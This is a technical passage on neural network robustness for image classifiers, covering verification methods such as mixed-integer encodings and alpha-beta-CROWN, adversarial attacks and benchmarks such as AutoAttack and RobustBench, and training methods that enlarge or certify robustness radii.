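If z = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y = t, so the neuron is on. If z = 0, the first and third force y = 0, so it is off. The solver finds the exact minimum of the margin subject to these conditions and the limits of the ball.

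If z can take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions describe the triangle. The third condition requires z to be at least y/u, and substituting z = y/u into the fourth gives y ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l). A mixed-integer solver typically starts with this relaxation and then branches on the values of z, so it also performs a kind of branch and bound. Tighter ranges [l, u] help by shrinking the triangles and making some neurons stable.

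The time this takes depends heavily on the network. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, the networks in the table above all have 200 hidden neurons. The solver finished every query for the one trained through the relaxation, but reached the one-hour limit on the others. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* uses this encoding for its groups of balls and merges them at a hidden layer. Images of the same class tend to be more alike there than in their pixels, so fewer additional neurons become unstable.

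### How alpha-beta-CROWN combines the two

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and does most of its computation without general solvers. The alpha and beta in its name are two sets of parameters that it adjusts while computing a bound.

The alphas are the slopes of the lower lines. Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, the verifier can treat the bound as a function of all the slopes and increase it by gradient ascent. It can stop at any time without making the result unsound. In the last example, with slope a for the second neuron, the bound on [−1, 1] is

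0.1 − a − |2a − 0.5|.

CROWN's choice, a = 0, gives a bound of −0.4. Gradient ascent moves a to 0.25, which raises the bound to −0.15, the same value the triangles give. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the verifier optimises the bounds on hidden neurons and on the output jointly. Better slopes alone can't cross the convex barrier, because each line is still a relaxation of a single neuron.

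The betas enforce the splits. In the case where the first neuron is on, x must be at least 0, but a linear bound minimised over the whole interval ignores this condition. Suppose the second neuron's slope is 1, so that the bound is x − 0.4. Its minimum on [−1, 1] is −1.4, at x = −1, which doesn't belong to this case. For any β ≥ 0, the function

x − 0.4 − βx

is no larger than x − 0.4 wherever x ≥ 0, so its minimum over the whole interval is still a valid bound for the case. With β = 1 it equals −0.4 everywhere, which is the true minimum of x − 0.4 for x ≥ 0. Adjusting the slope as well gives a better result. At a = 0.5 and β = 0 the bound is 0.1, which completes the proof.

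In this example the verifier could have cut the interval at 0. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the condition t ≥ 0 involves many inputs and earlier neurons, so it doesn't correspond to a smaller ball or box. Adding the beta term only requires changing the coefficient of t when the backward pass reaches that neuron. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the verifier no longer has to solve a linear program for each case, and that a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases in parallel as matrix multiplications.

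Cutting planes tighten the bounds further by linking several neurons. If the search has shown that no adversarial example in the ball has two particular neurons both on, then every adversarial example satisfies z_1 + z_2 ≤ 1, and the verifier can add this condition to all the remaining cases. A component called BICCOS derives such conditions from the cases already closed.

The 2025 version added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that it has already proved safe and narrows the ranges of hidden neurons. On networks that certify the stability of a control system, this reduced the problem size and the total running time by more than half. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists all these techniques except Clip-and-Verify in its description of the current verifier. It also lists, for smaller networks, a mixed-integer encoding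 that uses the optimised ranges.

### Reusing work between radii

Bisection requires many nearly identical queries, and verifiers have usually started each one from scratch. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, keep some results from earlier queries. When branch and bound rules out a case, it has shown that no adversarial example in the ball has a certain combination of on/off ReLU states. They call this combination a conflict and store it.

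A conflict found at one radius stays valid at every smaller radius, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. In the example with the interval [−1, 1], the verifier proves that g is positive whenever the first neuron is off, so it never has to examine that case again for a shorter interval around 0. A conflict may not hold at a larger radius, because the larger ball may contain an adversarial example with the excluded combination. Each query therefore inherits conflicts only from queries at larger radii. A solver for true/false formulas checks the inherited conflicts at each step and can close a case immediately or deduce the state of another neuron. For example, if neurons 1 and 2 cannot both be on and neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 must be off.

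Elsaleh and colleagues added this to the general-purpose verifier Marabou. They tried to determine a fully connected network's robustness radius to within 0.001 at each of 1,000 MNIST images.

| | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per image | 315.6 s | 233.5 s |
| Radii determined before the time limit | 160 | 185 |

Reusing conflicts made the search 1.35 times as fast, but 815 of the 1,000 radii remained undetermined. The verifier recorded an average of 107 conflicts per image, but inherited conflicts closed a case or fixed a neuron only about eight times.

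The order of the queries may limit the gain. In a plain bisection, each new radius is larger than every radius proved robust so far, so the conflicts from the successful proofs don't apply. If no query has timed out, the only usable conflicts come from queries that stopped early because they found an adversarial example. The same method achieved a larger speedup, 1.92 times, on a control problem where the verifier repeatedly halves the input box. There, each new query's box lies inside the previous one, so the query inherits all of the previous query's conflicts.

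### Certifying an averaged classifier instead

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for a different classifier, which adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the label that the network gives most often. If that label has probability p above 1/2 at x, it remains the most likely label after any change to x with l_2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the normal distribution function used in the concentration argument. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16. The proof depends only on the noise and not on the network's linear regions, so it works for networks of any size or type. However, the original network may have an adversarial example much closer to x. The certificate is also probabilistic, because the method estimates p by sampling. Some variants have no closed formula for the radius and find it by bisection instead.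 *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports the lower end of the final interval, so stopping the search early can only make the reported radius smaller.

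## Attacks as measurements of the distance to the decision boundary

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the robustness radius rho(x), while a certificate gives a lower bound. Most attacks need little more than gradients, and they can run on networks far too large for exact methods. How close an attack's bound is to the true radius depends on how far from x the network's local affine map still approximates the network well.

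### One gradient step

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method together with their linear explanation of adversarial examples. It computes

x' = x + ε sign(∇ loss(x)),

where the loss measures how badly the network predicts the correct label, and "sign" turns each coordinate of the gradient into 1, −1 or 0. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the most efficient l_infinity change, so the smallest ε that changes the label is the exact radius. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, note that the method also works well on ReLU networks, because they are piecewise linear.

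The method can miss the nearest boundary point if that point lies in another linear region. Take the earlier network g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x_1) − 3 ReLU(x_2 − 1) at the point (0.5, 0.5). The second neuron is off there, so the gradient's x_2 component is zero. The step changes only x_1 and reaches the boundary at ε = 1.5, twice the true l_infinity radius of 0.75.

A single step can also jump over an adversarial region. If g(t) = |1 − t| − 0.2, the label differs only between t = 0.8 and t = 1.2. Starting from t = 0, the attack succeeds with ε = 1 and fails with ε = 1.5, so trying several values of ε is worthwhile.

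### DeepFool

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, applies the linear classifier's distance formula repeatedly. At the current point x_k, it computes the margin m_j over each rival class j and divides it by the length of its gradient. It then picks the rival with the smallest result and moves to the nearest point of that rival's linearised boundary:

x_(k+1) = x_k − m_j(x_k) ∇m_j(x_k) / ‖∇m_j(x_k)‖².

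On a ReLU network, the length of DeepFool's first step is exactly d_D, the l_2 distance to the boundary that the local affine map would have if it applied everywhere. If the real boundary is elsewhere, DeepFool recomputes the gradients and takes another step. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) reports that it typically stops after about three steps.

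DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. From (0.5, 0.5), its first step leads to (2, 0.5), which lies on the real boundary at a distance of 1.5 from the starting point. It stops there, even though the true l_2 radius is 0.949.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent searches for an adversarial example within a ball of fixed radius r around the input. It takes many small gradient steps that increase the loss. If a step leaves the ball, the method moves the point to the nearest point inside. For an l_infinity ball, this means limiting each coordinate to within r of its original value. Because the method recomputes the gradient at every step, it can adjust its direction when the point crosses from one linear region of the network into another. To measure the distance to the decision boundary, one repeats the search with different radii.

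Whether the search succeeds depends on where it starts. For r = 0.8 in the example, a search that starts at (0.5, 0.5) moves only x_1, ends at (1.3, 0.5) with g = 0.7, and fails. If it starts at a point of the ball where x_1 > 0 and x_2 > 1, both neurons are on, and sign steps lead to (1.3, 1.3), where g = −0.2. About 15% of random starts meet this condition, so the probability that at least one of ten random starts leads to an adversarial example is 81%. With thousands of inputs, the share of useful starts may be far smaller.

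### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for a short change directly. It minimises

‖v‖² + c · max(0, m(x + v)),

where m is the original class's margin over its closest rival. The first term keeps the change short, and the second is positive until the label changes. If c is too small, the minimum lies short of the boundary. In the example, c = 2 leads to a change of length 1, which leaves the label as it was, while any c of at least 3 leads to the boundary. The attack therefore repeats the optimisation for many values of c.

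Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar objective with the training loss. Carlini and Wagner compared several alternatives and found that the difference between scores worked best. But the optimisation still follows local gradients. If it starts at (0.5, 0.5), it never changes x_2 and gives a distance of 1.5, the same as DeepFool. On the small networks where GeoCert could find the exact radius, the attack overestimated the average radius by about 46%.

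Brau and colleagues compared several attacks on correctly classified test images close to the boundary. Their reference for each image was the shortest adversarial change that any of three methods found. The table shows how much each method's average l_2 distance exceeded the reference average.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Network evaluations per image (CIFAR-10) |
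|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 30% | 25% | 22% | 26% | about 3 per class |
| Decoupled direction and norm | 10% | 10% | 19% | 12% | 1,000 |
| Penalty search, as in Carlini-Wagner | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% | about 50,600 |

The decoupled method follows the gradient on a sphere around x, shrinking the sphere after a success and enlarging it after a failure. The true overestimates may be larger than these, because the reference distances also come from attacks.

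### Flat and misleading gradients

Gradient masking occurs when an input has adversarial examples nearby but the network's gradients do not lead an attack to them. It can arise without any change to the decision boundary. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss at margin m is ln(1 + exp(−m)), whose slope has size 1/(1 + exp(m)). Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 1,000 leaves every label and radius unchanged, but it turns a margin of 1 into 1,000, where the slope is so small that a computer stores it as zero. The gradient sign method then returns the original image. The Carlini-Wagner objective avoids this problem because it uses the margin itself, whose gradient does not vanish when the margin is large.

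Long training can have a similar effect. Burfitt and colleagues trained networks well past the point of lowest test loss and found that gradients far from the boundary were increasingly likely to vanish, and many were computed as exactly zero.

Other defences change the gradients, on purpose or as a side effect. A network that first rounds its inputs has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and one that adds random transformations has a different gradient on every run. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They handled rounding and similar steps by running the real network forwards but replacing the step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. They handled randomness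 by averaging the gradient over many runs. The earlier attacks had failed to measure how small the distances to the boundary were.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, reduces the risk of such failures by running four attacks and counting an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and use different losses. FAB, like DeepFool, projects onto linearised boundaries, but it also pulls the search back towards the original image. The Square attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

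If Square or FAB breaks images that the two gradient searches could not, the gradients may be misleading. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that neither attack broke any such images on its own networks.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to more than 120 models. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one specific defence, and lists each model's lowest accuracy under any attack. The table gives selected RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 at an l_infinity radius of 8/255.

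| Network | Accuracy without attack | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-winners-take-all, 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable neural ODE, 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

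The last network leads the list, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. The network's developers used adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, and added 300 million synthetic images.

Accuracy under even a standard set of strong attacks can overstate robustness. MeanSparse adds an operation to the same network that suppresses small deviations of internal features from their average. This raised the AutoAttack score by 1.6 percentage points, but an attack that used a smooth approximation of the operation lowered the score below the original network's. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack reduced a MeanSparse network's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, according to RobustBench. The neural ODE defence lost seven points to adversarial examples built against its base network. For k-winners-take-all, thirty restarts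 of Square caused most of the additional drop.

For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual l_infinity radius is 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a MeanSparse network as the leading RobustBench entry, with 78.80% accuracy without attack and 62.12% under AutoAttack. Adaptive attacks might lower this second figure too. Outside RobustBench, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network with about a billion parameters.

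### The nearest direction and random directions

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network can keep its label under random noise and still score 0.0% under attack. High-dimensional geometry explains much of the difference. Suppose the boundary is a single hyperplane at distance rho from x. Along a direction at angle θ to the shortest path, the distance to the hyperplane is

rho / |cos θ|.

In n dimensions, the angle θ between two random directions is close to 90°, and the median of |cos θ| is about 0.67/√n. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input dimensions, so the boundary along a typical random line through x is about 82 times as far away as the nearest boundary point. If the radius is 0.1, the typical distance is 8.2. Sampling random directions therefore gives very little information about rho(x).

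The direction an attack finds is far from typical, but it need not be unique. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how many such directions there are. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions, all at right angles to one another.

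The table shows how many of the 100 images had an adversarial example within a given l_2 distance along the first and the tenth direction. The counts follow from accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially at an l_2 radius of 0.5.

| l_2 distance | Ordinary, first direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarial, first direction | Adversarial, tenth direction |
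|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, a perturbation of size 0.25 in the tenth direction is nearly as effective as one in the first. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated regions.

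The search found 50 directions for every image, more than an exact search could find if the network were a single affine map. With ten classes, the boundaries around one class would then be parts of nine hyperplanes. After at most nine exact searches, every remaining direction would be parallel to all of them and never change the label. An inexact search could find some extra directions even in the linear case, but bends in the boundary are the more natural explanation.

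The boundary might still be close only along the 50 chosen directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of the first two directions and used a binary search to find the boundary along each. They repeated this with the first three directions, and so on up to all 50. The distance to the boundary rose smoothly but less than in proportion to the number of directions, with most of the growth in the first few dimensions. Occasionally the boundary between two chosen directions was much farther away than along either of them. The results cover only sampled directions where the boundary point was a valid image, which was the case for at least 40% of them for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

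The adversarially trained network also had flatter decision boundaries. To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with a smooth unit, because a ReLU network's boundary is flat within each linear region and has corners where regions meet. The type of training affected both the distance to the boundary and its curvature far more than the choice between two architectures did.

MNIST was harder to measure. For more than 95% of the images, the search found fewer than 30 directions, probably because many MNIST pixels are already at the limits of the valid range.

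### The volume of the boundary

Burfitt and colleagues use attacks to estimate the size of the decision boundary rather than its distance from one image. They draw random points and run the gradient sign method with a small ε on each. The share of points whose label changes estimates the volume of a thin layer around the boundary, made up of the points whose robustness radius rho(x) is at most ε. For small ε, this volume is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface volume, the high-dimensional counterpart of area.

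The samples came from the whole input space, from around the training data, and from around points between classes. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with a smaller boundary tended to be more accurate on new images. For fully connected networks, the relationship varied with the dataset.

Short attack distances are better for estimating the decision boundary's total volume, because the affine map at the starting point is more likely to be accurate over a short distance. But each adversarial example the attack misses lowers the estimate, so vanishing gradients away from the data can make it too low. A small total volume also doesn't guarantee large robustness radii at test images, since the boundary may still pass close to them.

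### When an approximate distance has a provable error

Brau and colleagues asked when a simple measurement is guaranteed to be nearly right. Their method computes the gradient of the margin at x once and follows it in a straight line until the margin reaches zero. Let t(x) be the length of this line. For a classifier with two classes, they proved that for every ρ between √2 and 2 there is a width σ such that

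t(x)/ρ ≤ rho(x) ≤ t(x) for every x closer than σ to the boundary.

The upper bound holds because the line ends on the boundary. The lower bound needs two things. The gradient at x must point in nearly the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and the boundary near that point must be nearly flat. Both hold close enough to the boundary if the margin is a smooth function whose gradient never vanishes there. For ρ ≈ 1.461, the width σ is at least

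0.135 × (smallest gradient length) / (largest second derivative),

with both values taken over a suitable band around the boundary. A linear classifier has a second derivative of zero, so σ is infinite.

If σ is known, the theorem turns t(x) into a certificate. For any ε below σ, the radius of x is more than ε whenever t(x) is larger than ρε. If x is within σ of the boundary, its radius is at least t(x)/ρ, which is more than ε. Otherwise its radius is at least σ, which is also more than ε.

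ReLU networks don't satisfy the smoothness condition, so the bound can fail. In the two-input example, the boundary has a corner at (2, 1). From (1.99, 0.999), the gradient leads straight to the vertical piece, so t = 0.01. The slanted piece is only 0.0041 away, so the ratio is 2.4, above the largest ρ the theorem allows. The ratio stays at 2.4 as the point moves straight toward the corner, so no positive σ works. Brau and colleagues suggest treating the network as an approximation of a smooth function. However, rounding off the corner over a width w gives a second derivative of order 1/w, so the guaranteed σ shrinks with w.

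They estimated σ from a sample of test images as the smallest distance at which the ratio exceeded ρ. For ρ ≈ 1.461, the estimate was 0.59 for MNIST and 0.13 for CIFAR-10. They then ran four attacks on images closer to the boundary than σ, limiting the size of the changes to t(x)/ρ. All the attacks failed on MNIST and on traffic signs, but some succeeded on a few images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. So when σ is estimated, t(x)/ρ is a good approximate lower bound on the distance to the boundary, but not a certified radius.

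### The gap between attacks and certificates

The number of images that an attack and a certificate leave undecided depends on how the network was trained. RobustBench includes a five-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 that was trained to be easy to verify. At an l_infinity radius of 8/255, it classifies 32.64% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, and its certified accuracy is 32.24%. Only 40 of the 10,000 images remain undecided, so both the attack and the certificate are nearly exact for this network.

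By contrast, the attack and the triangle relaxation left 46% of the images undecided for the MNIST network that Salman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples.

The verifiable network with the narrow gap on CIFAR-10 labels only 44.73% of the images correctly without any attack. The leading RobustBench network labels 93.68% correctly without an attack and 73.71% under attack, but the leaderboard lists no certified accuracy for it.

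## Training experiments that move region boundaries and decision boundaries away from the data

Training can narrow the gap between attacks and certificates by moving the decision boundary, which changes the robustness radius, or by moving the region boundaries, which may only make the radius easier to prove.

The two effects come apart if we change the regions and keep the function fixed. Suppose the sum t entering a neuron lies between 1 and 3 throughout a ball, so the neuron is always on and outputs t. On this range,

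t = 2 + ReLU(t − 2) − ReLU(2 − t),

so two unstable neurons can replace the stable one without changing any output in the ball. The network is exactly as robust there as before. But at t = 2 the triangle relaxation now allows any value from 1.5 to 2.5 instead of exactly 2. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* does something similar to whole networks. A program called ReluSplitter makes stable neurons unstable while preserving the network's function, and the same properties become harder to verify.

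Moving region boundaries therefore doesn't necessarily change the robustness radius. Training usually changes the regions and the function together, so an experiment has to show which change caused an improvement.

### The maximum-margin regularizer

Croce and colleagues designed a training penalty that pushes both kinds of boundary away from each training point. It uses d_B, the distance to the edge of the linear region, and d_D, the distance to the decision boundary of the region's affine map:

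MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D(x)/γ_D).

The constants γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and each term is zero once its distance reaches the target. The distance d_D is negative if the network mislabels x, so mistakes always add to the penalty. Training minimises the average of the cross-entropy loss plus λ MMR(x), where λ sets the penalty's weight.

In the earlier two-input network, with both targets equal to 1, the point (0.5, 0.5) has d_B = 0.5 and d_D = 1.5 in l_2. Its penalty is 0.5, all from the region boundary. The point (1.7, 0.2) has d_B = 0.8 and d_D = 0.3, so its penalty is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9.

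In practice, Croce and colleagues average each term over several of the closest hyperplanes, using fewer of them as training proceeds. Averaging moves more hyperplanes in each step. It also helps verifiers, because every unstable neuron slows them down, not just the one with the nearest hyperplane.

They compared this penalty with other training methods on the same convolutional architecture. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies. Each cell gives standard accuracy (without any attack), accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, in percent. The last two come from the first 1,000 test images.

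| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Traffic signs, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 / 26.0 / 0.0 | 90.5 / 4.0 / 0.0 | 92.9 / 37.0 / 0.5 | 75.4 / 9.0 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 99.2 / 97.0 / 0.0 | 88.5 / 78.5 / 27.0 | 93.2 / 70.5 / 19.0 | 73.0 / 47.5 / 11.5 |
| Through a linear relaxation | 98.7 / 95.6 / 95.6 | 78.3 / 67.6 / 67.6 | 84.4 / 63.9 / 63.4 | 61.1 / 53.4 / 52.0 |
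| MMR | 98.4 / 94.0 / 94.0 | 85.5 / 66.8 / 66.4 | 86.7 / 50.5 / 50.4 | 65.4 / 42.5 / 39.0 |
| MMR and adversarial | 98.8 / 96.4 / 96.4 | 85.5 / 73.4 / 69.3 | 85.1 / 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.6 / 52.1 / 45.8 |

The radii after the dataset names are measured in the l_infinity norm. The third method, by Wong and Kolter, trains on a bound from the same linear relaxation that Fast-Lin uses.

On all four datasets, the certified accuracy with MMR is higher than the ordinary network's accuracy under attack. Since an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, the penalty must have increased the true share of robust images, not just the share that a verifier can prove robust. The same argument doesn't show that MMR beats adversarial training, because adversarial training's accuracy under attack is higher than MMR's certified accuracy in every column. On CIFAR-10, however, the relaxation-trained network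 has a certified accuracy of 52.0%, while the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy is at most 47.5%.

The penalty also makes verification much faster. For an ordinary MNIST network, a mixed-integer solver limited to two minutes per image took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images, so nearly every query must have reached the limit. For networks trained with various values of λ, the solver took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images.

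### Penalising only the decision boundary

To test whether the region term matters, Croce and colleagues also trained networks with only the d_D term and compared networks with similar test errors. The next table gives the average l_2 radius over 1,000 test images as a range, from a certified lower bound to the upper bound found by the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | Both terms | Only d_D |
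|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.69–1.69 | 0.35–1.69 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.48–1.48 | 0.20–1.62 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 0.69–0.69 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.12–0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.50–0.85 | 0.31–1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.68–1.18 | 0.13–1.15 |

Adding the region term raised the certified bound in all six comparisons, by a factor of 1.4 to 5.3. The two ranges separate only on traffic signs, so that is the only dataset where the bounds prove that the average radius increased. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the ranges overlap, so the certified bound could have risen without any increase in the average radius. For the Fashion-MNIST network with one hidden layer, the attack found closer adversarial examples when training included the region term.

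The traffic-sign network with one hidden layer is also useful for testing attacks, because the single-region theorem gives its exact radius on 12,596 of 12,630 test images. The Carlini-Wagner attack overestimated the radius by at least 10% on 18.5% of the whole test set, and by 235% in the worst case. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while computing the exact radii and lower bounds took 1,701 seconds.

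Because linear regions are small, Liu and colleagues changed what the penalty measures. They compute linear bounds that hold throughout a chosen ball, even when it spans many regions, and penalise inputs that lie too close to the resulting hyperplanes.

### Robustness in several norms at once

A network trained for one norm may have no guarantee in another. Croce and Hein tested this with l_1, l_2 and l_infinity balls, none of which contained another; on MNIST their radii were 1, 0.3 and 0.1. They then applied the MMR penalty to l_1 and l_infinity distances together, because guarantees in these two norms within one region imply guarantees in every l_p norm.

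The table gives results for this combined penalty. An image counts as robust only if the label is constant on all three balls. The last column gives the highest certified accuracy among ten networks trained in other ways.

| Dataset | Standard | Under attack | Certified | Best other network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.0% | 87.6% | 79.2% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.4% | 56.5% | 47.1% | 13.2% |
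| Traffic signs | 84.0% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 2.0% |

The other networks failed for different reasons. On MNIST, attacks reduced the accuracy of the network trained with MMR in l_2 to 21.4%, so it was fragile. The network trained with MMR and adversarial examples in l_infinity kept 95.9% accuracy under attack and may well be robust in all three norms, but its certified accuracy was zero because the verifiers couldn't prove it.

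On traffic signs, the combined penalty's certified accuracy of 47.6% is higher than the accuracy under attack of every other network except one trained adversarially in all three norms. This again shows that a penalty on both boundaries can enlarge true radii. On CIFAR-10, however, the penalty made standard accuracy much lower, at 53.0% compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network.

### Why adversarially trained networks resist certification

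Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues introduced, replaces each training image with an adversarial version of it. The ideal objective is to find weights that minimise the average of

max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of loss(x + v),

the worst loss in the ball around each training image. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so projected gradient descent searches for a bad v, and the network then trains on x + v. The loss at the point it finds is a lower bound on the worst loss. Repeating this for every batch pushes the decision boundary away from the training images in the directions that the attack can find.

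Adversarial training might increase the margin, but its objective has no term that limits the number of unstable neurons or the looseness of their relaxations. The earlier one-input network g(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) never changes its label, so every attack on it fails, yet the triangle relaxation certifies a radius of only 0.7 around 0.

A recent example is the adversarially trained MNIST network in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). It classified 98.97% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at radius 0.1, but alpha-beta-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The paper lists the network's certified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten failures are weak evidence for that figure, since they would occur about 11% of the time even if 20% of test images could be verified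 within the time limit. The networks of Croce and colleagues give firmer evidence, with 97.0% accuracy under attack and 0.0% certified accuracy on 1,000 images.

### Stable neurons and a nearly linear loss

Xiao and colleagues (2018) attacked the verification problem directly by training neurons to be stable. If a neuron's input lies between l and u over the ball, the product lu is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for one that stays strictly on or off. Their method adds the penalty

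−tanh(1 + lu)

for each neuron. The penalty is about −0.96 for the range [0.5, 2], 0 for [−1, 1] and almost 1 for [−2, 2]. It doesn't mention the decision boundary, so the method combines it with adversarial training.

For the radii in their own comparison, Croce and colleagues quote certified accuracies of 94.3% on MNIST and 45.9% on CIFAR-10 for the method of Xiao and colleagues. MMR with adversarial training reached 96.4% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10. Its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.6%, compared with 61.1% for the method of Xiao and colleagues. The comparison is not fully controlled, because Xiao and colleagues used the whole test sets and their code was not available.

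Local-linearity regularization, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019, allows neurons to switch as long as the loss stays close to its linear approximation. It penalises

γ(x) = max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of |loss(x + v) − loss(x) − v·∇loss(x)|,

together with the change v·∇loss(x) that the gradient predicts at the v found. The triangle inequality explains why this should help:

loss(x + v) ≤ loss(x) + |v·∇loss(x)| + γ(x).

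If the terms on the right are small, no change within the ball can increase the loss much. Training to keep them small also discourages masked gradients, since the loss near x must stay close to the linear prediction from the gradient at x. But the method estimates γ(x) by a gradient search, which may miss the true maximum, so a small estimate doesn't certify robustness. Thousands of region boundaries can cross the ball even when γ(x) is small, so the network may remain hard to verify with a method that has to consider each unstable neuron.

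### From interval bounds to mixed losses

Certified training replaces the attack with a verifier. For each training image, the verifier computes a lower bound on every margin over the ball, and the loss uses these bounds instead of the actual margins. This loss is an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, so reducing it makes the network more robust and easier to verify.

Interval propagation gives the loosest of the common bounds but has worked best for training. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2018, started with the ordinary loss and gradually increased both the radius and the weight of the interval loss, because training was otherwise unstable. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden neurons and tighter linear bounds for the output, then gradually moves to intervals alone during training. Shi and colleagues later shortened the schedule with better initial weights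 and a regularization term.

Melis and colleagues cite two explanations for the surprising finding that looser bounds train better networks. Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure of tighter relaxations to a loss that is less continuous and harder to optimise. Mao and colleagues showed that interval training changes the network so that its interval bounds become fairly tight, while training with other relaxations does not.

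Pure interval training restricts the network so strongly that standard accuracy suffers. Newer methods therefore mix attacks and bounds. SABR runs an attack and computes interval bounds only on a small box around the point it finds. TAPS trains the first part of the network with intervals and the second with attacks. MTL-IBP simply adds the two losses,

α loss_bound + (1 − α) loss_attack,

where α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an image has a margin of 1.5 at the attacked point and an interval bound of −2. With two classes, the losses are 0.20 and 2.13, and for α = 0.01 the mixture is 0.22. The bound affects the training without dominating it.

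The mixed loss is generally neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst loss. This doesn't weaken the final guarantees, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

### The accuracy paid for certificates

VNN-COMP 2026 includes six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Before the competition, alpha-beta-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds per image on each network's 10,000 test images.

| Dataset and l_infinity radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
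|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

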